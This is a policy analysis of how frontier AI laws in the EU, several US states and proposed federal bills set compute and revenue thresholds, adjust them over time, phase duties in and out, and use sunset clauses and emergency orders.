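Article 51 of the EU's AI Act reserves its heavier duties for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which puts it under the same duties. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, and it considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users.

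California includes the 10^26 threshold in its definition of a frontier model, so a model below the threshold doesn't qualify. New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's law in its definitions, obligations and penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment, signed in March 2026, aligned it with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which borrows many of its core obligations from the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. CSIS counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same trend.

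| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Further test for the heavier duties | Heaviest duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, rebuttable, with designation below it | None | Testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | As in California, with a state oversight office |
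| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), "large" tier | 10^26 | Over three years, more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Safety framework and annual independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | 10^26 | Over three years, more than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

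GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set with shared scope and definitions, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that such laws could become a de facto national standard. The shared scope and definitions let companies comply with all three laws at once, but they also mean that all three leave out the same models. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's heavier duties but none of the three state laws.

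The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, sorts developers more finely. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from Obernolte's broader Great American AI Act. Under the July text in the U.S. House of Representatives, anyone who trains a model above 10^26 must publish a transparency report when deploying it and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large developer must also register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and pay an outside auditor to check each year that it follows the framework. A very large developer must also retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. This is much harder to judge than whether a company followed its own framework, and the bill requires it only for the richest companies.

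The federal and state money tests cover different companies. Suppose two developers have each trained a model above 10^26. One has spent $2 billion on AI in three years and earned $100 million, so it is large under the federal bill but not in California. The other earns $600 million a year, mostly from ordinary software, and has spent $700 million on AI in three years, so it is large in California but not under the federal bill. The federal test is better at finding serious AI developers, but it requires revenue as well as spending, so a lab that sells nothing stays out of the upper tiers however much it spends. Dropping the revenue test from the large tier would bring such labs into it and have little effect on small companies, since few of them spend $1 billion on AI.

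Mixing company-level and model-level definitions creates a less obvious gap. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, training one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but its transparency reports and framework have to cover only its frontier models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models took more than 10^26 operations to train and that several of its Opus models took less. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer but could release those Opus models without a transparency report. A drafter could close this gap by requiring a covered company to report on all its general-purpose models above a much lower compute threshold.

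Congress now has stronger bills before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released. SAFE would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or the inputs it uses to develop frontier models.

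### Who may move the threshold, and in which direction

| Law or bill | Who decides | Permitted direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | When necessary |
| California SB 53 | State legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Advice every year from 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years |

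The Commission changes its threshold by delegated act, a measure that the EU's legislature has empowered it to adopt. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that by another three. Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the result. Any drafter could use these criteria. A compute threshold is simple and lets developers know in advance whether they are covered, but it is hard for outsiders to verify, as the inflated outside estimates of Anthropic's training runs show. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition,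 where that is consistent with the state law's purposes. If Congress adopted a threshold that could only rise, the threshold California's department recommends would probably rise too.

The upward-only rule is in section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act. It tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that the law covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of algorithmic and hardware efficiency, development costs and inflation. But the power is only to increase the thresholds, and the review every two years considers only whether an increase is warranted. Rising efficiency is a reason to lower a compute threshold. The Under Secretary would have to consider it and could not act on it. (The clause also refers to lettered subsections of section 2, where the July text has numbered paragraphs. Someone should fix that before a court has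 to.)

Suppose the bill became law in January 2027 and efficiency kept rising sixfold a year. At the first review, in January 2029, the Under Secretary might find dozens of fairly ordinary models above the threshold and some small models below it that were as capable as those Congress had worried about. The sensible response would be to free many of the ordinary models from the bill's duties and cover the dangerous small ones, but the bill permits only the first change. If the threshold rose to 10^27 operations, a developer staying just below it could build a model that would have taken about 3.6 × 10^28 operations in 2027, 360 times the threshold Congress chose.

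There is a reasonable case for the rule. Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), says the bill focuses on only a "handful of companies". A startup's investors can rely on that promise if no official can extend the law to new companies without a vote in Congress. The rule also keeps the agency from expanding its own jurisdiction. Upward is also the right direction for the dollar thresholds, since a fixed amount covers more companies every year.

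For compute, though, the rule against lowering the threshold does little for small developers, because the dollar tests already protect them. If the threshold fell to 10^25, a startup that had spent less than $1 billion would have to file transparency and incident reports, but wouldn't need a framework, audit or verifier. Even those lighter duties matter, since a violation can cost up to $1 million a day. Still, the rule most benefits rich companies whose efficient models use less compute than the threshold.

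A better clause would allow the dollar thresholds to move only upward and the compute threshold to move either way. To reassure investors, Congress could limit each reduction to a factor of ten and require the agency to publish its reasons. Congress could also write a schedule of reductions into the statute, so that the threshold tracked efficiency even if the agency did nothing. For example, a threshold that started at 10^26 and fell threefold a year would reach 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. The schedule would lower the threshold too far if efficiency stopped improving, so the agency would need the power to halt it.

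Dealing with a single unusual model requires a designation power rather than a schedule. The July text lacks one, and even its emergency orders apply only to models above the compute threshold. Designation has drawbacks. Small companies can't be sure in advance that the law won't reach them, and a company that disagrees will sue. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a power that the regulator would use rarely and would have to justify each time. Under the EU's version, a developer can also get its model excluded by making a good enough case.

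### How long a duty takes to start

A duty can take effect months after a company crosses a threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts a company's money on the first day of each month, which can delay the duty by up to a month. The company then has 90 days to publish its framework or, if it is very large, to retain a verifier. The verifier must report at least every six months, so its first report may come about ten months after the company crossed the threshold.

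The wait is longer when the law is new. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and very large developers then have a year from the first licence. The table adds up the bill's periods, assuming everyone uses all the time allowed. Its last column shows how much more capability a given training run would yield by the end of the delay, measured in equivalent compute, if efficiency rose sixfold a year.

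| Event | Periods | Total | Efficiency gain meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company becomes large and must have a framework | 1 month + 90 days | 4 months | 1.8-fold |
| A company becomes very large and receives its first verifier's report | 1 month + 90 days + 6 months | 10 months | 4.4-fold |
| The bill passes and the first verifier reports | 180 days + 1 year + 6 months | 2 years | 36-fold |
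| A regulator lowers a threshold, if the bill allowed it | 180 days + 180 days + 90 days | 15 months | 9-fold |

The two-year figure is optimistic because it assumes the Under Secretary licenses a verifier on the day the rules are ready. The bill sets no deadline for licensing one.

The 15-month figure is hypothetical. It adds up the bill's 180-day deadline for its other regulations, its 180-day minimum wait before a changed threshold applies, and 90 days for companies that newly qualify. Over 15 months, efficiency gains would offset nearly all of a tenfold cut before it took effect. The bill as written only allows thresholds to rise, so the 180-day wait merely keeps some companies under duties for six months longer than the Under Secretary thinks necessary. A drafter who also allowed reductions should shorten the wait for them.

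California's law has no 90-day period, but it counts revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that earned $490 million in 2027 would avoid the heavier duties for all of 2028, even if its revenue reached $3.9 billion by growing eightfold, the annualised rate Todd found for frontier companies in 2026. Illinois gives companies longer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the first audits at January 1, 2028, nearly 18 months after the governor signed the law, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also wait 18 months, although its emergency powers would start almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. At sixfold efficiency gains a year, the same amount of compute can do about 15 times as much after 18 months.

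The tolerable delay depends on how quickly new models arrive. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-4.5, and companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so a six-month delay can last for a whole generation of models. As a rough rule, the full set of duties should be in force within three months of the threshold being crossed, and a drafter who needs more than six months should lower the threshold to compensate.

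Many duties need much less time. A company can report incidents and keep records from the first day. Testing before release needs no grace period either, because a company that isn't ready to test can postpone the release. Ninety days is generous for a safety framework, since the major developers already publish them voluntarily, according to the findings in SB 53. Audits are harder because they depend on someone else being available, but politics can shorten even that wait. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, a year before Illinois requires an audit, though hiring an auditor is only the first step.

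A statute can also start a time limit earlier, when training begins. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both cover developers once they begin training a frontier model. If the training run takes four months, a 90-day period that starts with it will end before the model is ready. This works for compute thresholds because the developer chooses the total in advance, but it wouldn't work for test scores.

Lowering the threshold to allow for a delay is simple arithmetic. If the indicator grows g-fold a year and the duty takes d years to start, then

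trigger level = level at which the duty should be in force ÷ g^d

Suppose Congress wants to have a verifier's first report by the time a company's three-year AI spending reaches $10 billion. If that total triples every year and the report takes ten months, the trigger should be $10 billion ÷ 3^(10/12), or about $4 billion. If the trigger were $10 billion, as in the July text, the company's total would be about $25 billion when the report arrived.

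### Switching duties off

Drafters have given much less thought to how duties end. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that meets the definition once meets it permanently. The law's revenue test, however, resets every January. The FRONTIER Act's financial tests reset every month, and the same level determines when a company enters and leaves coverage.

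Suppose a developer has trained a model above 10^26, has enough revenue for the large tier and has spent about $1 billion on AI over three years. Each month, the three-year total adds the newest month of spending and drops the oldest, so it moves up and down even if the company's plans haven't changed. The table compares the bill's single threshold with a rule that starts duties at $1 billion and stops them only when the total falls below $700 million.

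| First day of month, 2029 | AI spending, previous 36 months | Single level at $1 billion | On at $1 billion, off below $700 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $980 million | Off | Off |
| February | $1,010 million | On | On |
| March | $1,020 million | On | On |
| April | $990 million | Off | On |
| May | $980 million | Off | On |
| June | $1,010 million | On | On |
| July | $1,005 million | On | On |
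| August | $985 million | Off | On |

With a single threshold level, the company's status changes four times in seven months, although its spending stays within 2% of that level. The 90-day period adds to the problem because it runs from the date when a developer "first qualifies". That date is February 1, so the framework is due on May 2, when the company isn't a large developer and doesn't need one. On June 1 it qualifies again, and on a literal reading the framework is due immediately. By August the company could drop it. As a result, the company pays lawyers to track its status, and the public gets safeguards for only a few weeks at a time.

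The gap between the on and off levels should be wider than the indicator's ordinary noise, which is considerable for capability scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If duties started at 155, the model would fall just short, but a few more test results could put it over. An interval about seven points wide suggests that duties which start at 155 shouldn't stop until the score is below 148. Unlike its spending, a company's best score can't fall unless it retires the model, so an off rule for capability would more often depend on how long the frontier has gone without a meaningful rise.

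That calls for a minimum quiet period, in which the indicator must stay below the off level, or stay flat, before duties can stop. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month count already has some of this effect, but unevenly. On the spending test alone, a company that spent $30 billion at an even pace and then stopped would remain in the top tier for two more years, while one that spent $10.5 billion at an even pace and then halved its spending would drop out within four months.

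Two years would be a sensible minimum quiet period for a trigger tied to the pace of AI progress. About 15 months passed between the spread of talk about a pretraining wall and the acceleration in OpenAI's results. If those results had been flat in between, a one-year quiet period would have ended shortly before the acceleration. If a plateau turns out to be permanent, the longer period keeps unneeded duties in place for a second year. For a single model, six months may be enough. In the EU, the developer of a designated model must wait at least that long before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must bring new reasons.

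A rule that ends duties after two years of slow progress should not count time spent in a deliberate pause. This matters particularly for a law like the SAFE AI Act, which would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. If those limits worked, progress would slow, and after two years the rule would end the limits that had slowed it.

Duties shouldn't end automatically even when an indicator has been flat for a long time, because progress may have shifted to a source it doesn't measure. The regulator should first have to publish a written finding on which sources of progress have slowed, what other indicators show and how much harm existing models are causing. The FRONTIER Act already requires something similar for emergency orders. An order must state the criteria for ending it, and the Secretary of Commerce must give written reasons for lifting it or refusing to.

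Companies will reasonably object that a regulator could keep duties in force for ever by never writing the finding. A deadline would help: the bill gives the Secretary 14 days to answer a request to lift an emergency order, and a decision about the whole frontier might need 90. If the regulator missed the deadline, the duties would continue, but companies could ask a court to compel an answer. Letting the duties end by default would be simpler, but safeguards would then lapse whenever an understaffed agency missed the deadline.

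Duties that concern existing models shouldn't switch off when progress slows. The duties to secure a model and report incidents involving it should last as long as the company stores or deploys it. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach to audit reports, which a large developer must keep for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years. But repeated assessments of whether safeguards will cope with the next generation of models can safely stop if progress reaches a lasting plateau.

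### What must exist before the trigger fires

A law that provided no agency, staff or duties until a company crossed a threshold would have trouble taking effect. Someone has to know that a company has crossed it, and the best evidence is in the company's own records. The EU deals with this by requiring developers to notify the Commission, but a regulator still needs an office to receive notifications and staff who can tell whether a compute total is plausible. Those staff also need some information about companies close to the threshold, so a light duty to register should start well below it.

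Incident reporting has the same problem. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set up a confidential channel for reports. If that work began only when a trigger fired, there would be no such channel for the first six months. California's law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel that the public can use too, and it encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. Those reports are an easy way to learn about harm from models below the threshold, although voluntary reporting is bound to be patchy.

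Test methods take longer to develop. The regulator has to settle the tasks and the token budget, and it needs earlier results for comparison. The findings on token budgets in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, drew on shorter cybersecurity tasks that AISI had run on 11 models released over a year. An agency that opened on the day of the trigger would have one alarming result and nothing to compare it with. It would also have to choose its methods while the company most affected argued for whichever ones gave the lowest score.

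Legislators have already run into the shortage of qualified auditors. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits, but only from 2030, to give what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a "nascent industry" time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement. In the FRONTIER Act, the heaviest duty cannot start until the Under Secretary has licensed at least one verifier with the capacity to take on work. If the agency has no staff to review applications, or no applicant qualifies, no company will need a verifier, however much it spends on AI. The availability of verifiers is in effect a second trigger, independent of any indicator of AI progress. The bill does require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on the market for verifiers, so Congress would learn of a shortage.

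Funding needs the same advance planning. Amendments to the Illinois bill made large frontier developers pay proportional fees to cover the cost of running the law, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Such fees work while there are large frontier developers to charge. An agency funded only by fees would have no income before the duties started, when it should be hiring and testing. It would also lose its income when the duties switched off, just as it needed to watch for conditions that would revive them. A fixed appropriation for the core staff avoids both problems, and fees can pay for the extra work once heavy duties apply.

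The staff of a standing agency will have an interest in finding reasons to use their powers, and the sponsors of an upward-only threshold are right to take that seriously. But the permanent part of the agency can be small, with enough people to measure the indicators, update the tests, license auditors and receive reports. Its powers over companies can stay limited until the trigger fires. If AI progress then hit a lasting plateau, the unneeded burden would be mostly a modest public budget, much less than the cost of keeping every developer under heavy duties.

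## Writing an expiry date and a renewal procedure

The Cato Institute says most major provisions in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would expire after three years, and calls this perhaps the greatest concern about the draft. The limit applies to the preemption of state laws and the federal standards center. DLA Piper reports that it also applies to section 111, which requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and section 112, which requires licensed audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft with Obernolte, gives the expiry date of the preemption but doesn't mention that the safety duties would expire too.

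Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office justifies the limit on preemption in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) by saying it would force Congress to stay engaged, a kind of argument that predates Congress.

### The case for temporary laws, and the replies

Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for only two years at a time. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts that he expected the rule to make legislators regularly reconsider the army in a public vote. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry gave a more practical reason for putting an expiry date on an import tax, arguing that the president or a single house could otherwise block its repeal.

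An expiry date shifts the advantage from a law's supporters to its opponents. A president, one house or 41 senators could end federal AI duties by blocking their renewal, even if most of Congress wanted to keep them.

The best argument for temporary AI laws is that Congress will know more later. Gersen reasons that deciding in stages raises the chance of choosing the right policy when the first decision is likely to be wrong, as it surely is for AI. But better information may not help if legislators take less care over a law because it is temporary. And if the first decision was right, the expiry date adds the work of renewal and gives opponents an easy chance to kill a good law. In practice, according to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, legislatures rubber-stamped extensions of most of the American sunset laws of the late 1970s.

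Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts that expiry dates lead lawmakers to learn. She argues that interest groups often keep lawmakers from using what they learn, and that lawmakers can't tell in advance which provisions should expire or when. She therefore recommends a presumption in favour of laws without expiry dates, though a weaker one for emergencies and experiments.

An AI law is an experiment only if someone records conditions at the start and compares them with the results. Utah's legislators came close to learning in Gersen's sense when they narrowed the disclosure duty and extended the state's AI law in the same session. This is weak evidence for expiry dates, because it concerns one modest rule in one state and the legislators could have narrowed a permanent law too.

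Gersen also argues that people overestimate new and vivid risks, so a temporary law limits the damage from a panic. Some AI legislation may be a reaction of this kind. But Gersen concedes that the public can also worry too little before a danger becomes obvious, in which case a sudden rise in concern corrects the earlier mistake. An expiry date applies in both cases, and public fear fades with time even if the danger remains.

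The sharpest disagreement is over lobbying. Gersen expects repeated votes to make lobbyists more honest, because legislators can punish a false claim at the next vote. This would be valuable for AI, where companies know far more about their models than Congress does. Kysar thinks repeated votes let Congress keep extracting money and favours from interest groups, which must keep paying to protect a benefit. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, reply that Kysar's argument is compelling for tax law but applied too broadly.

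Tax is an extreme case, with 69 federal provisions due to expire in 2010 alone by Kysar's count. In AI law, preemption is the provision most like a tax break, because it benefits a few rich companies that would lobby for its renewal. The benefits of safety duties are spread across the whole public, while the companies that bear the costs only have to block a renewal bill to end them. Lobbying therefore makes an expiry date on safety duties much riskier than one on preemption.

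### Which provisions should expire

An expiry date makes most sense for a provision that rests on an uncertain prediction and would be expensive to keep if the prediction failed. Licensed audits are an example, because they will cost a lot and nobody yet knows whether private organizations can judge a frontier developer's safeguards well. Incident reporting should be permanent, because it is cheap and useful even during a plateau in AI progress.

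| Provision in the June draft | Expiry date in the draft | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state laws (section 121) | Three years | Keep a short term |
| Safety frameworks and audits (sections 111 and 112) | Three years | Expire, but well after the preemption |
| Incident reports (section 111) | Three years | Permanent |
| Standards center (section 102) | Three years | Permanent |
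| Whistleblower protection (section 113) | None reported | Permanent |

The draft's worst choice is the expiry date on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government can't build the expertise to regulate AI in days or even months. The draft would raise the center's funding from $15 million to $100 million a year and let it pay critical technical experts more than the normal federal scale. If that authority were about to end, many of those experts would leave before Congress voted on renewing it.

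Congress already controls the center's budget, so it can keep control of the center without an expiry date. An expiry date would give it more leverage. A summary of *Sunset Legislation in the States*, a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, describes sunset reviews as a bargaining tool that gives legislatures influence over agencies' agendas. That influence would be a drawback here because the center has to publish test results some members won't like.

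Permanent provisions can also lose their effect when the provisions they depend on expire. Section 113 of the draft would protect employees who report violations of federal AI law. If the framework and audit duties expired, breaking a safety framework would no longer violate those duties, and an employee who reported it would probably lose the protection, even though section 113 would still be in force. Bullock already considers the protection too narrow because it doesn't cover reports of serious dangers that break no law. Extending it to those reports would solve both problems.

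An expiry date also doesn't ensure that a failed programme ends. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, traces how a subsidy meant as a local fix for a temporary problem grew in size and scope until it was extremely difficult to repeal. Licensed auditors could also become a lobby for renewal, so the drafter still has to arrange for an honest evaluation.

### Whether the duties or the preemption should end first

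The order of expiry determines who can regulate frontier developers afterwards.

| What has expired | Federal safety duties | State laws on AI development | Who regulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | In force | Blocked | Federal government |
| Safety duties only | Gone | Blocked | Nobody |
| Preemption only | In force | Enforceable | Both |
| Both | Gone | Enforceable | States |

If the safety duties expired before the preemption, developers would face only laws of general application, such as product liability. Under the June draft, the duties and the preemption would both end three years after enactment, so this couldn't happen by default. It could easily happen at renewal, when companies would lobby for the preemption and against the duties. Congress might extend the preemption (section 121) in a must-pass spending bill and let the duties (sections 111 and 112) lapse.

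One sentence would prevent that: "Section 121 has effect only while sections 102, 111 and 112 are in force." It includes section 102 because without the center, no one could license the auditors. It would also restore the states' powers if a court struck down the federal duties.

An even better design would have the preemption expire several years before the duties. The states would then regain their powers while the federal duties continued, and companies that wanted a single national standard would have to ask Congress for a new one. Congress could update the duties in exchange. This puts the burden of getting a bill passed on the companies, which have the most resources to do it.

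The drawback is that companies might have to comply with both federal and state rules. Rep. Erin Houchin, who supports the draft, warns of a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). If AI progress reached a lasting plateau, such a patchwork would be a serious and unnecessary burden. So far, however, the three states with frontier AI laws have largely copied one another, and companies could go back to Congress if that changed.

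States also need to be ready when the preemption ends. The draft would stop them from establishing, keeping in effect or enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock mainly objects that the preemption would block laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as AI becomes more dangerous. If it ended in 2030, California would be left with a law written in 2025. The draft should let states pass laws during the preemption to take effect when it ends, and specify that suspended laws resume automatically.

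The same gap can occur when a law first takes effect. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives, large developers have at least a year after enactment to publish a safety framework, but the preemption in section 9 has no delayed start. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", but it is unclear whether that covers existing laws. If it does, California's framework duty would stop up to a year before the federal one began. To avoid this, each part of the preemption should start when the corresponding federal duty does.

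Section 9 has no expiry date either. It also protects developers that have no federal duties. The bill's safety requirements apply only above 10^26 operations, but the preemption covers anyone who trains an AI model, so a state couldn't require a safety audit of a dangerous model that fell below the federal threshold. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold, more companies would escape federal duties and states still couldn't impose their own. Limiting the preemption to developers that the federal duties cover would fix this.

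### How long the term should be

Politicians have so far set these terms by bargaining. The Future of Privacy Forum recounts that in 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, then a five-year compromise, before the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The June draft's preemption is much narrower and would last three years.

AI can change a lot in three years. OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in 29 months, and efficiency gains can make a fixed compute threshold obsolete in that time. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the draft would turn today's floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. A ceiling set in 2027 could be badly out of date by 2029.

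That is a reason to give preemption a short term, but not to give safety duties one. An expiry date is a poor way to keep duties current, because even a one-year term would be slow compared with AI progress, and Congress would have to pass a bill for each update. Agencies can change their rules faster. The June draft sensibly lets the Commerce Department set minimum standards for safety frameworks by regulation.

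Short terms also take more legislative effort. Gersen's comparison comes down to a simple sum:

effort = E₁ + δᵏ × E₂

Suppose a permanent law takes 100 units of effort to pass, a temporary one takes 70 to pass and 70 to renew, and legislators discount future effort by 10% a year. Counting only the first renewal, the temporary law takes 70 + 51 = 121 units with a three-year term and 70 + 24 = 94 with a ten-year term. This leaves out the effort of defending a law between votes, which Gersen expects to be lower for short terms because opponents can wait for the law to expire. Companies can wait too, since one that expects audits to end in two years has little reason to build its safety work around them.

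Each renewal is also another chance for a law to lapse. If every renewal had an 80% chance of passing, a law with a three-year term would need three renewals to reach its tenth year and would have about a 51% chance of getting there. A law with a six-year term would need only one, so its chance would be 80%. Anyone who mainly fears that safety duties will end too early should therefore want them to have long terms.

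The electoral calendar also matters. A new Congress begins in January of every odd-numbered year, and unfinished bills lapse when the old one ends. A three-year term that starts when the president signs the law may therefore end at a good or a very bad time for passing a renewal.

| Law signed | Law expires | House elections in between | How long the sitting Congress has had |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | March 2030 | 2028 | 14 months |
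| December 2027 | December 2030 | 2028 and 2030 | 23 months, but some members have just lost their seats |
| February 2028 | February 2031 | 2028 and 2030 | 1 month |
| December 2028 | December 2031 | 2030 | 11 months |

The February 2031 date is the worst because a renewal bill that failed to pass in 2030 would have to start again in a Congress that was still appointing its committees. A statute should name a calendar date, and December 31 of an odd-numbered year is a good choice because Congress has nearly a year to act and no House election that year. Renewal terms of two, four or six years keep later expiry dates in odd-numbered years, while three-year terms put every other expiry date in an even-numbered year.

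For a law signed in March 2027, the preemption could expire at the end of 2029 and the framework and audit duties at the end of 2033. That would return the states' powers in under three years and allow nearly seven years to assess whether the federal duties are worth keeping.

### Evidence and a vote before the date

Under the June draft, audits must begin within a year of enactment and continue every six months. If they began at the deadline, developers would go through four rounds, in months 12, 18, 24 and 30, before the law expired. If an evaluator waited for three rounds, only a year would remain to study them, publish the findings and get a bill through both houses. Congress would probably vote on evidence from one or two rounds.

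The draft relies heavily on the standards center for evidence. The center would brief Congress on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, and from 2028 it would recommend each year whether to update the main definitions. These reports would be useful, but the center's future would depend on the same renewal vote, so it would have a reason to emphasize danger and its own success. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would be more independent. Under Section 122, it would identify federal rules that affect AI innovation or unduly burden AI infrastructure, but it would not have to assess whether the safety duties work.

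A better clause would have the center supply the data and the Government Accountability Office write the evaluation, with full access to unredacted audits. The evaluation should be due at least a year before the expiry date and should cover:

- what problems the audits found, and whether developers fixed them
- what the duties cost, compared with what companies and supporters predicted when Congress passed the law
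- how several indicators of AI progress have moved, and whether any slowdown looks temporary
- how much harm existing models are causing

The comparison with earlier predictions would make Gersen's argument about honest lobbying more realistic. Legislators can punish a false claim only if someone recorded it, and under the June draft's three-year term, some members who heard the original claims would leave before renewal.

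Even an excellent evaluation has no effect on renewal if no one schedules a vote. Roll Call reports that objections to a federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal of the law on sharing cyber-threat information. A dispute unrelated to AI could delay the renewal of an AI law in the same way.

Gersen describes a procedure that Senator Edward Kennedy proposed in 1979 for reviewing federal agencies. The president would send recommendations to Congress, and if the committees hadn't acted on them within a year, each house would automatically vote on them. Congress never enacted a general system of this kind. An AI sunset clause could send a renewal bill to the floor six months before expiry, with limited debate so that a minority of senators couldn't block it. Kysar (2019) notes in *Dynamic Legislation* that procedural devices can remove the threat of a filibuster and other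 barriers to legislating.

Kysar pointed out in earlier work that Congress enforces its own procedural rules and can ignore them when it likes, so a guaranteed vote would protect a law from neglect better than from determined opponents. That protection is still worth having, because neglect is the easiest way to lose a safeguard that most members support.

### What survives a lapse

A statute should also specify what remains after an expiry date. Funding and legal authority can run out at different times. The June draft authorizes funding for the standards center for 2027 through 2029. If the president signed it in March 2027, the center's powers would last until March 2030, but the funding authorization would not cover the final months. Congress can fund an agency without a current authorization, but the center would have to hire and plan without knowing whether Congress would do so.

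The duty to keep records should outlast the duty to produce them. The FRONTIER Act requires very large developers and their verifiers to keep unredacted assessment reports for five years. If Congress added a three-year expiry date to the whole bill, the duty to keep those reports could end when the first report was about a year old. A company could then delete evidence that the government would need if progress resumed. The bill's exemption of confidential reports from freedom-of-information requests should also outlast the duty to produce them.

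The bill shields a licensed verifier from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it has assessed. If that protection expired, a verifier might be sued over work it did while the protection was in force. The text should settle in advance whether such work stays protected, because verifiers will otherwise charge for the risk or refuse to assess models.

Some safety practices would continue after the law expired. *After the sunset*, an article on expired laws, shows that temporary legislation can affect even compliance that doesn't depend on enforcement. The largest developers published safety frameworks before any law required them, so they would probably continue, but they would have less reason to keep paying for outside audits that might embarrass them. A drafter who can make only a few duties permanent should choose the ones companies are most likely to abandon, as long as they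 are cheap enough to justify during a plateau.

### Emergency orders as temporary decisions

An expiry date can apply to a single decision as well as a law. On June 12, 2026, the government used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the company withdrew it from all customers to ensure compliance. Bullock criticizes the lack of due process. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would replace such improvised action with emergency orders that expire unless the Secretary of Commerce justifies them again.

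The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only by making a new finding based on the current facts. If the Secretary had published relevant test methods, each finding would have to include an assessment that used them.

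A restriction could therefore last 135 days without being renewed, and would need three renewals to last a year. The Secretary must publish each renewal, with redactions where necessary, and notify Congress within three days. The company can challenge it in court.

This is a good use of an expiry date because stopping a model is expensive, the facts can change within weeks, and renewal takes one official with evidence instead of a majority in both houses. An order could still lapse because the Secretary was distracted or under political pressure. Congress would hear of the lapse within seven days after it happened, but two weeks' advance notice would be more useful.

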